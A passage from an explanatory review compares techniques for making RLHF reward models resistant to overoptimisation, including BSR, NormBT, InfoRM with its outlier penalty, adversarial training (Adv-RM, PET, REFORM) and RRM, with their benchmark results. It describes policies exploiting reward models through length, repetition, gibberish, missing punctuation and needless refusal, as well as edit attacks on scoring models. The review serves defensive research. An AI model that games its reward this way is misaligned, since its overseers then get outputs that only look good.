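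BSR reduced the variation in hidden-state norms. With the plain loss, the norms shifted on unfamiliar prompts or responses, while with BSR they stayed in much the same range. The penalty's direct effect is too small to explain this. In the plot for Qwen2.5 3B, an open model from Alibaba, the norms lie between about 174 and 186, and the model's average scores during policy training ran from about 1 to 3. Since ‖w‖ is close to one, the score is roughly the length of the component of h along w. By Pythagoras, removing a component of 3 from a vector of length 180 shortens it by only 0.025. Most of the reduction in variation must therefore come indirectly, from how the penalty changes the backbone's weights.

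The same figures give reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the plotted range covers individual responses, the largest hidden-state norm is about 3% above the middle of the range. Increasing the norm by that much without changing the direction would raise a score of 3 to about 3.1, so differences in direction would have to account for most of the variation in scores.

### Four tests of generalisation

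Hong and colleagues define overoptimisation without reference to a policy. A reward model overoptimises, in their sense, if its accuracy rises on familiar data while it stagnates or falls on unfamiliar data. Many researchers would call this overfitting. To measure it, they used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four responses each from a pool of 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold reward and labelled all the pairs. Training used 51,200 prompts and two of the four responses to each. The tests varied what was new:

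- In-domain: the other two responses to the training prompts.
- New prompts: unseen prompts, with responses from the same 17 models.
- New writers: the training prompts, with responses from four models outside the pool.
- Both new: unseen prompts, with responses from those four models.

The last three tests have four responses per prompt, so the researchers used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the gold ranking. τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means a pairwise accuracy of 80%. Each cell below gives the result for the plain Bradley-Terry loss, then the result with BSR.

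| Base model | In-domain accuracy (%) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

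BSR helped the two 3B models most and made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its largest gain was about 1.2 points of pairwise accuracy, for Qwen2.5 3B when both the prompts and the models writing the responses were new. When the same reward model was trained with the plain loss, its accuracy on unseen prompts fell by about 6 points if the responses came from new models instead of familiar ones. The choice of models that write the training responses therefore mattered much more than BSR did.

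Hong and colleagues also tried other losses. One divided each score gap by the combined size of the two scores, so that training could not lower the loss by enlarging all the scores. It did worse than the plain loss in every test, with a τ of 0.528 for Qwen2.5 3B when both prompts and writers were new. They conclude that the size of the hidden state carries useful information, so training should restrain it gently and not remove it from the score. Another loss added terms that push chosen scores up and rejected scores down. The researchers expected this loss to increase the variation in norms, and it also did worse than the plain loss.

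### Policies trained against BSR

Hong and colleagues tested whether BSR also helps a policy by using RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm simpler than PPO. RLOO draws several responses to a prompt and rewards each for scoring above the average of the others. They drew two responses per prompt, so only the difference between the two scores mattered. Moving all the scores towards zero therefore cannot help the policy by itself, and any benefit must come from changes in how the reward model separates responses to the same prompt.

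The first run trained a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy for five passes over the prompts, using the Qwen2.5 3B reward models from the previous tests. The gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with BSR. Yang and colleagues saw the gold reward of their baselines collapse in their PPO runs. The plain model's gold reward did not collapse here, but these runs kept a KL penalty, which Yang and colleagues did not use.

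The second run used reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B and 80,000 preference pairs from the company Skywork. The plain reward model was the one Skywork had published. The policy again had only 1.5 billion parameters. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a reference model's and adjusts the win rate for length.

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
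|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
| Plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Reward model with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02 |

The paper's abstract reports that BSR reduced length by 40% and increased win rate by 7%. The 40% is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, and the reduction is still 39% relative to the policy trained with the plain reward model. The 7% is a relative increase over the plain reward model, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.61 percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error for this small difference. The reduction in length is much clearer, and because policies commonly exploit length, it is better evidence that BSR removed an opportunity for exploitation.

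RM-Bench sorts its preference pairs by difficulty, and the two responses in a hard pair differ subtly. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, the 8B reward models' accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. For the policy run, Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.001, which gave 52.1% on hard pairs and 85.0% on easy ones. They cite earlier findings that accuracy on hard pairs predicts how well a trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs barely does.

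### How distance scales the gradient

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bases a different correction on another consequence of the gradient formula for w. When a reward model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair whose hidden states are further apart changes the head more. Suppose the gap is −1.2 in both pairs, so that the prediction error, the first factor in the gradient, is 0.77 for each. If the hidden states are 2 apart in one pair and 20 apart in the other, the gradients have lengths of about 1.5 and 15, and the second pair changes the head ten times as much.

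This relation is exact for the reward head, but Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound for the backbone. They assume that when two hidden states are close, they also respond similarly to a change in the backbone's weights. Under that assumption, a close pair cannot produce a large update, but a distant pair might not produce one either. The assumption can fail, since two different texts might reach nearly the same hidden state by different routes through the network. Measurements support the general pattern, with the gradient growing with the distance between hidden states among pairs that had nearly the same prediction error.

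This matters because a small difference in text can decide which response is better. A program with one logical error looks almost the same as the correct version, so their hidden states are likely to be close, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer look very different. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of any category in RewardBench.

The correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

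(running average of the distance) / (distance in this pair)

Training treats this weight as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower its loss by moving hidden states apart. With a running average of 10, the two pairs in the example get weights of 5 and 0.5, and both change the head by the same amount. NormBT changes how much each preference pair counts during training. It adds no penalty, sets no limit on the hidden states, the scores or the policy, and uses no responses from outside those pairs.

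Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives RewardBench accuracy with the plain loss, then with NormBT.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 → 76.9 | 75.2 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
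| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, as expected from the diagnosis. In the last setting, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. The running average was essential. Without it, average accuracy for Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback dropped to 67.8%, well below its level with the plain loss, because the typical distance drifts during training and changes the size of every update.

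They also ran a best-of-N test with up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using the same design and type of gold model that Yang and colleagues had used for GRM. NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than the plain loss and its other variants did. On RM-Bench, NormBT had a similar but smaller effect than BSR, raising accuracy on hard pairs from 29.5% to 32.5% and lowering it on easy pairs from 84.6% to 83.8%.

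NormBT risks giving extra weight to partly arbitrary judgments, because the two responses in a close pair may be about equally good. Xie and colleagues argue that in well-curated data a small distance often marks a meaningful distinction that the model has not learned yet. Yang and colleagues tested GRM with deliberately corrupted labels, but Xie and colleagues did not do this for NormBT.

Their experiments include an outside test of BSR. With Gemma 2B and Unified-Feedback, BSR averaged 72.23% on RewardBench, compared with 72.25% for the plain loss. The safety score rose by about one point and the reasoning score fell by about one. This gives no sign that BSR improves accuracy in general, though it is a single setting with a small model, and BSR had also done little for the smaller models in the original tests.

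### An information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues limit the information about a response that the reward model can use to compute the score. Their method, InfoRM, inserts a narrow layer between the hidden state and the score. An encoder turns the hidden state into the means and variances of 128 or 256 normally distributed variables. The model samples a value for each variable to form a vector S, the latent representation. A small network, the decoder, computes the score from S.

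The training objective uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let X be the text that the reward model reads and Y the judge's preference. InfoRM aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards a representation S that predicts the preference. The second penalises any information S contains about the text beyond the preference. Researchers call this trade-off an information bottleneck.

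Neither quantity can be computed directly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimise a lower bound on the whole expression. Removing the condition on Y can only increase the second term, since S depends on the preference only through the text. The resulting quantity, I(X; S), is at most the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for a given text and any fixed distribution, for which they choose the standard normal. For the first term, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the observed preference provides a lower bound, up to a constant. With the Bradley-Terry model supplying that probability, the training loss becomes

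Bradley-Terry loss + λ · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

where each KL term compares the encoder's distribution for that response with the standard normal.

If the encoder gives one coordinate of S mean m and variance v, that coordinate's KL divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). When m = 0 and v = 1 for every response, the divergence is zero, but the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information. To tell responses apart, it needs means that differ by more than the noise. If its mean is 2 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one, with a variance of 0.25 for both, the divergence is 2.3 per response. With λ = 0.1, the value that worked best, the penalty for the pair is 0.46. That is large beside the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 for equal scores, so a coordinate this precise has to predict preferences very well to reduce the total loss. Features that do not help to predict the judge's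 choice add to the penalty without reducing the Bradley-Terry loss, so training should remove them.

Like the Bradley-Terry loss alone, the objective does not take into account why a feature predicts preferences. The bottleneck removes features with little or no predictive value, which a large network might otherwise memorise, but it can keep a feature, such as length, whose correlation with preference is strong but misleading. In the experiments, policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to weaken at least the preference for length. InfoRM acts on the hidden state through a layer that compresses it. Like BSR and NormBT, it trains only on preference pairs, without adversarial responses.

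### Exploiting responses as outliers

The latent representation can also help detect exploitation. Miao and colleagues compared responses from a policy before and after reinforcement learning and asked GPT-4 to flag those that exploited the reward model, based on heavy repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. In InfoRM's latent space, the flagged responses lay far from those of the original policy, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close.

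The researchers measure this by the Mahalanobis distance. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the original policy's latent vectors, the distance of a response with latent vector s is

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This distance accounts for how much normal responses vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A response 5 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 0.5, while one 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. The ordinary distance is 5 for both. When the researchers tried ordinary distance, exploiting and normal responses overlapped heavily.

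They report the same pattern for four language models on 15 datasets. Huang and colleagues had found a similar separation in a policy's hidden states. According to Miao and colleagues, outliers in a standard reward model do not reliably correspond to exploitation, so the bottleneck seems to produce the separation. However, the experiments do not show whether subtler exploitation also produces outliers, because GPT-4 checked for only three conspicuous patterns, and a fluent, relevant but false answer matches none of them.

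The distance also helps show when to stop training. If ordinary latent vectors are roughly normally distributed in 128 dimensions, their typical distance from the mean is about 11.3, and only 1% lie beyond about 13. When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, the share of its responses beyond such a limit stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping at that point gave a better policy than training to the end or training with a KL penalty.

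### Penalising distance during policy training

The extension of InfoRM, called IBL, subtracts the distance from the reward during reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − κ · D(s)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike InfoRM itself, IBL acts on the policy. It is also the only one of these methods that meets adversarial responses, because it applies to whatever the policy writes during training. The reward model learns nothing from these responses and continues to overrate them, but the penalty makes them less profitable.

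The KL penalty compares the probabilities of individual tokens, so it penalises a policy for expressing the same content in unusual words. IBL penalises such rewording only slightly, provided that the latent representation does not depend on the wording.

Miao and colleagues connect IBL to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which a policy maximises the lowest reward compatible with the data, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. The argument assumes that the true reward is θ · h(x, y), with fixed features h and unknown weights θ. The preference data give an estimate θ̂ and a region around it that should contain the true weights. The region is narrow in directions in which the training responses vary a lot, and wide where they vary little. For a given response, the lowest reward within the region is

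θ̂ · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where B sets the size of the region. The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance from the origin. Measuring it from the average ordinary response instead gives the IBL penalty.

The paper calls the two objectives theoretically equivalent, but the proof covers a simpler model than the one in the experiments. It assumes a linear reward, whereas InfoRM's decoder is nonlinear. It also assumes that the responses in the preference data are drawn independently from the original policy and that the features average zero. The proof finds the worst weights separately for each response, although a single set of weights must apply to all of them, so the result is more cautious than the objective it starts from. The derivation does explain which errors IBL can catch, because it shows that a response gets a large penalty if it moves in a direction in which ordinary responses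 hardly vary. If the reward model has learned the wrong weight for a feature that varies widely among ordinary responses, such as length, a policy can move some distance along that feature to exploit the error before the penalty becomes large.

### InfoRM and IBL in practice

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The reward models were trained on two sets of human comparisons published by Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and the policies were then trained with PPO. There was no gold reward, so GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won, then the percentage it lost, and the rest were ties.

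| Comparison | Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard | Helpful | 58.5–13.9 | 40.5–20.1 | 75.5–8.6 | 71.1–13.4 |
| | Harmless | 63.6–7.6 | 69.2–6.5 | 68.6–9.5 | 69.7–5.9 |
| InfoRM against standard with KL penalty | Helpful | 64.4–9.9 | 63.1–12.1 | 70.5–9.1 | 62.1–14.7 |
| | Harmless | 34.9–28.4 | 25.1–27.3 | 37.6–32.9 | 29.7–37.8 |
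| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | Helpful | 28.2–24.2 | 25.8–20.8 | 31.5–19.4 | 31.5–28.1 |
| | Harmless | 39.2–16.3 | 43.6–17.9 | 42.0–20.3 | 34.8–19.6 |

InfoRM beat the standard reward model by wide margins. It also won more often than it lost against three kinds of ensemble and against a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others. On the harmlessness prompts, however, a standard reward model with an ordinary KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and with Llama 3 and Qwen it won slightly more often. The paper still describes InfoRM's advantage over existing methods as consistent. The policy trained against the standard model without a KL penalty was easy to beat on the harmlessness prompts because it had deteriorated late in training.

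IBL added little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already prevented a visible decline. It added more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM's win rate still slipped towards the end of training. Miao and colleagues also report that policies trained with IBL produced very few outliers. This is weak evidence by itself, because IBL trains the policy to avoid outliers in the same latent space used to detect them. The GPT-4 comparisons are more independent of IBL's training objective.

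The bottleneck reduced accuracy on familiar preference pairs by almost nothing. On held-out pairs from the two Anthropic datasets, InfoRM scored within 0.4 points of the standard model in seven of eight comparisons and 2.4 points higher in the eighth. On RewardBench, which was unfamiliar to both models, it scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher. The resulting policies differed much more. With Mistral, the standard reward model ordered 73.7% of the helpfulness pairs correctly and InfoRM 73.6%, yet on prompts from the same dataset GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's response in 75.5% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 8.6%.

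## How does training on adversarial responses compare?

GRM, BSR and InfoRM train only on ordinary data and rely on a constraint to make the scores of other responses more reasonable. A developer can instead look for overrated responses and train the reward model to score them lower. In the earlier three-response example, no training pair included c, so the reward model could score it at 5 while a scored 1.5. A new pair with a chosen over c has a loss of 3.5, and the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, so training immediately lowers c's score. However, the developer first has to find c and know that it is worse than a.

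### Searching where two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that score above the prompt's average on the target (the reward model being improved) but very low on a second reward model. The policy's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the second model's score, and the researchers tried multiples between 8 and 12. With a multiple of 10, a response that scores 2 on the target and −1 on the second model gets a reward of 12, while a response that scores 2 on both gets −18.

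The method treats strong disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among responses from the search, where the models disagreed much more. This supports using large disagreements to find bad responses. It is also evidence against an older ensemble method that subtracts the models' disagreement from the reward throughout policy training, because small disagreements are mostly noise.

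A filter then keeps only the responses that the target scores above average and on which the models disagree unusually strongly. Each becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one from the original policy. The target must score this response above average too, so it is unlikely to be poor. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched it for failures again. They stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs per round made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the adversarial responses resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

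They also ran the search against three public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, all among the top performers on RewardBench. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. High accuracy on collected pairs did not prevent these failures.

### How much longer policy training lasts

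For the main test, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models and policies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a public preference dataset. Two language models and a larger reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM, an older method described below, was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was more stable.

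In a separate test with a gold reward, Adv-RM raised the policy's best score only slightly. Its main benefit was that the score fell much less afterwards. A developer who could stop training at the best step would gain little from Adv-RM, but in practice nobody can observe the gold score to find that step.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0% with adversarial training. It rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat pairs and 1.3 points on reasoning, but fell by 1.1 points on ordinary chat and 0.3 points on safety. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so these figures don't come from an independent test. They still suggest that a small number of adversarial pairs need not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

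### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, doesn't create any new preference pairs. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

average score of best-of-N responses − average score of reference responses + η · Bradley-Terry loss

where η sets how much the preference data count. The reward model being trained selects the best-of-N responses itself, while the reference responses come from a policy trained to imitate the dataset.

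This is close to the objective behind GRM, but Xu and colleagues avoid its intractable sum over possible responses by considering only best-of-N policies. Among these, the policy that selects with a given reward model always scores highest under that model. The strongest adversarial policy can therefore be found without policy training, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Each update lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, and the Bradley-Terry term penalises the change if it would put training pairs in the wrong order. A response can therefore keep a high score if the preference data support it.

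The sampling also limits which responses PET can correct. Xu and colleagues used N = 64, and a response that the policy produces once in a thousand draws has only a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Xu and colleagues claim that a policy can maximise the fine-tuned reward without a KL penalty. They tested this with PPO on a summarisation task, using models with one billion parameters. Another language model compared the policies' summaries with human ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won, followed by its KL divergence from the reference policy.

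| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained against the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained against PET did better than it had with the penalty. PET therefore replaced the penalty in this experiment, but its score of 40.8% was only slightly above the 40.2% for an ordinary reward model with the penalty. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET without a penalty scored 98.3% and ordinary PPO with one scored 91.8%. Both tasks are narrow, and the models were small.

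The results also show that a large KL divergence does not by itself mean that a policy is bad. Miao and colleagues likewise object that the KL penalty restricts the policy too much, but they replace it with another penalty during policy training. PET instead guards against exploitation only through the reward model.

Xu and colleagues also support PET with a theorem. If the network can represent the true reward and the preference data cover some good best-of-N policy, then best-of-N selection with the PET reward model does nearly as well as that policy. The bound on the difference shrinks with the square root of the number of preference pairs. The theorem doesn't cover the PPO experiment. Best-of-64 selection has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the policy it samples, while the PPO policy without a penalty ended at 114. The evidence that developers can drop the KL penalty therefore comes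 from the experiments. These measured policy quality, so they don't show how PET affects pairwise accuracy.

### Cheaper sources of bad responses

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), finds failures without training a policy by reinforcement learning. It guides a language model's choice of each token towards text that the reward model scores wrongly, producing good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. A policy trained on reversed preferences writes the bad ones. REFORM does this for only 5% of the training pairs, which enlarges the dataset by about 10%, and then retrains the reward model.

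The retrained models did better on average on padded, repetitive or misspelled test responses, but not on capitalised ones. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops are about three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from chance.

An older method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), builds training pairs without any search, by borrowing responses written for other prompts. It labels a response to the actual prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as tied. Since a borrowed response can be long and well formatted but still irrelevant, the reward model can no longer rely on length or formatting alone. With this data, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

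### Compute and data

None of these experiments included GRM, BSR or InfoRM, so they do not compare the two families directly. Their compute and data requirements are easier to compare. Training an ordinary 8B reward model and then a policy took Bukharin and colleagues 224 GPU hours. Each round of Adv-RM added 224 hours for the search and a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672. PET generates and scores 64 responses for every prompt in a training batch. RRM needs no search, but its training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

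A developer also has to repeat the search for each new reward model. Bukharin and colleagues tested responses that fooled one public model on the others and found little or no transfer. The loss functions of GRM and BSR don't have to be adapted to a particular reward model's mistakes, and they add little computation to training. This is the strongest practical argument for constraining hidden states.

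Adversarial training is resource-intensive, but its search produces responses that a developer can read. If they show that a reward model gives high scores to text without punctuation, the developer can look for the cause. A lower regularisation loss does not identify any particular failure.

### Failures that no search has found

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM cannot find a response that both of its reward models overrate. Such a response earned −18 in the earlier calculation, so the search avoids it. The two models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same preference pairs, and in the gold-reward test they differed only in the random order of their training data. If the human judges had favoured long answers or apologies, both models would probably have learned to favour them too.

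The end of the second round also means only that this particular search had stopped succeeding. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, criticise Bukharin and colleagues for not testing the improved reward models against other known attacks. They trained versions of a 3B reward model against several kinds of altered text and tested each version against all of them. Most of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. The insertion attack adds an unrelated sentence to a chosen response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the average accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

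| Trained against | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Shifted token vectors | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
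| All four combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against other kinds, but usually much less than training against those kinds directly. No version was trained against plausible word swaps, in which a language model proposes words that fit the context. These swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined version. The attacks could use up to 512 rounds of editing, so a high success rate doesn't mean that training was useless. Plausible swaps took an average of 83 rounds to succeed against the combined version, up from 49 before training. But a developer who tested only the attacks used in training would have overestimated the improvement.

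The combined training did help policies. With an 8B reward model and policy, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained against the combined version in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained against the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies had learned their own ways to raise the score, so the benefit extended beyond the specific edits used to train the reward model.

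A constraint on hidden states applies more broadly in principle than training on adversarial responses, because every response passes through the same network, including those nobody has thought to test. Pathmanathan and Huang concede a similar limitation in their own method, since generating every failure as text may be impossible. They suggest that strong guarantees would have to come from methods that work in a latent space, where one region can represent many different wordings.

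But GRM and InfoRM can both leave a learned bias in place, so a constraint that affects every response does not necessarily correct the ones that matter. RRM may handle biases that all reward models share better than Adv-RM or the constraints do. Its borrowed responses weaken the link between length and preference in the data, whether or not the models disagree about length.

### When the adversarial response is not worse

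Adv-RM labels the adversarial response as worse without checking it. In the gold-reward test, this label was almost always right, since in 99% of the attacks on training prompts, the target model ranked the adversarial response above another response and the gold model ranked it below. For the public reward models, four people judged 50 pairs per attack method without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed 100% of the attacks on the 27B model, 83% on the 70B model and 79% on the 340B model. In the remaining cases, they thought the adversarial response was better or about as good. Nobody checked the pairs used to train the 8B reward models in this way.

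An error rate of about a fifth would be no higher than common estimates for human preference data. But the errors may do more harm because they are unlikely to be random. The search selects for responses that the second model scores very low, so an unusual but excellent response that this model wrongly scores low would be labelled as rejected, and the target model would be trained to repeat the mistake.

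Using a language model to check the labels might not solve the problem. People confirmed 83% of the attacks against the 70B model, but one language-model judge confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can fool such judges as well.

PET avoids explicit labels but has a similar problem. Its fine-tuning lowers the score of whichever sampled response currently ranks highest, even when that response is the best one. Only the preference data can counteract this, and they may not contain any similar responses. PET's win rate was 36.0% with a KL penalty and 40.8% without one, which is consistent with the combination being too cautious.

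Tamber and colleagues chose adversarial examples whose labels are much more reliable. Their training penalises the reward model when an altered copy of a response outscores the original, and a copy with typos or an irrelevant sentence is very unlikely to be better. RRM's labels are similarly reliable, except when a generic response happens to suit several prompts. But these examples mostly teach the reward model about crude flaws. A fluent answer with a false claim is harder to generate with a reliable label, because someone has to check the claim.

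GRM, BSR and InfoRM do not label adversarial responses, so they cannot introduce this kind of error. But they also provide no direct evidence that a particular response is bad. Adversarial pairs provide that evidence when people can check the responses that a search finds. A developer could add these pairs to the training data and still keep a regulariser in the loss.

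## What does robustness cost in accuracy on preference pairs?

In their developers' tests, GRM, BSR and InfoRM mostly matched or beat ordinary training at ordering new preference pairs, even though a regulariser loosens the reward model's fit to the training pairs. Preference data contain noise as well as information, and a penalty limits how much of each the model learns.

### Why a penalty can raise accuracy

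Statisticians divide a model's error on new data into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the model's predictions were averaged over many training sets. Variance is the error that comes from chance features of one training set, such as a judge's careless choices. A penalty increases bias because the model can no longer fit every real preference, but it reduces variance because the model also fits less of the noise.

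A two-feature example shows how this affects the ordering of pairs. Suppose the true preference depends on how two responses differ in feature 1, with a weight of 1, and in feature 2, with a weight of 0.3. The differences are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The probability that the reward model orders a pair wrongly is then the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, divided by 180°. Suppose also that training finds the first weight exactly but misses the second by a fixed amount, and is equally likely to set it too high or too low. A penalty then halves the second weight or removes it.

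| Pairwise preference error (%) | No penalty | Second weight halved | Second weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misses by 0.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Training misses by 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

In the upper row, the moderate penalty nearly halves the error, and the complete penalty reduces it by less. The lower row corresponds to about sixteen times as much data, since errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of pairs. Both penalties increase the error in that row. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the regularisation weight grows, and the best weight should be smaller with more data.

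A penalty that shrank both weights by the same factor would not change which response scores higher in any pair, so a regulariser affects accuracy only if it changes the ratio of the weights.

### A backbone that cannot change

Freezing the backbone is the extreme case of constraining hidden states. Yang and colleagues compared frozen and fully trained models at three training set sizes. Each cell gives the frozen model's accuracy, then the fully trained model's.

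| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

Fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar pairs by 1.6 points and the fully trained model's by 6.0. Almost all of the frozen model's disadvantage is therefore bias, which more data cannot remove.

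The frozen model scored higher than the other model only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training pairs. GRM, trained on the same 8,000 pairs, beat both models on all three tests, scoring 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8%. A partial constraint did better than either extreme, as one would expect from the two-feature model.

At its limit, GRM's penalty differs slightly from freezing. If the text loss dominated completely, the hidden states would still change, but they would adapt to predicting text, and the preference pairs would have hardly any influence.

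### Sweeping the regularisation weight

Yang and colleagues call the regularisation weight α the most influential setting in GRM. They varied it for the 2B model and measured accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Accuracy was lower at both ends of the range, 0 and 0.1, than at the values in between, and they chose one of those, 0.01, as the default. With a linear reward head, 0.001 worked better.

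That sweep covers only unfamiliar pairs. A smaller comparison, using the ordinary SFT loss as the penalty, also includes familiar ones.

| Test set and training pairs | No penalty (%) | Weight 0.001 (%) | Weight 0.005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, 400K | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| HHH-Alignment, 400K | 73.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| MT-Bench, 400K | 71.2 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| Unified-Feedback, 40K | 68.8 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
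| HHH-Alignment, 40K | 70.3 | 80.7 | 72.4 |
| MT-Bench, 40K | 69.1 | 72.0 | 72.8 |

In five of the six rows, accuracy rises and then falls as the penalty increases. Even the heavier penalty leaves accuracy higher than no penalty does, so regularisation causes no net loss at these weights. On Unified-Feedback and HHH-Alignment, accuracy fell more between the lighter and heavier penalties with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, although in theory scarce data should tolerate a heavier penalty. These appear to be single runs, so the discrepancy may be chance.

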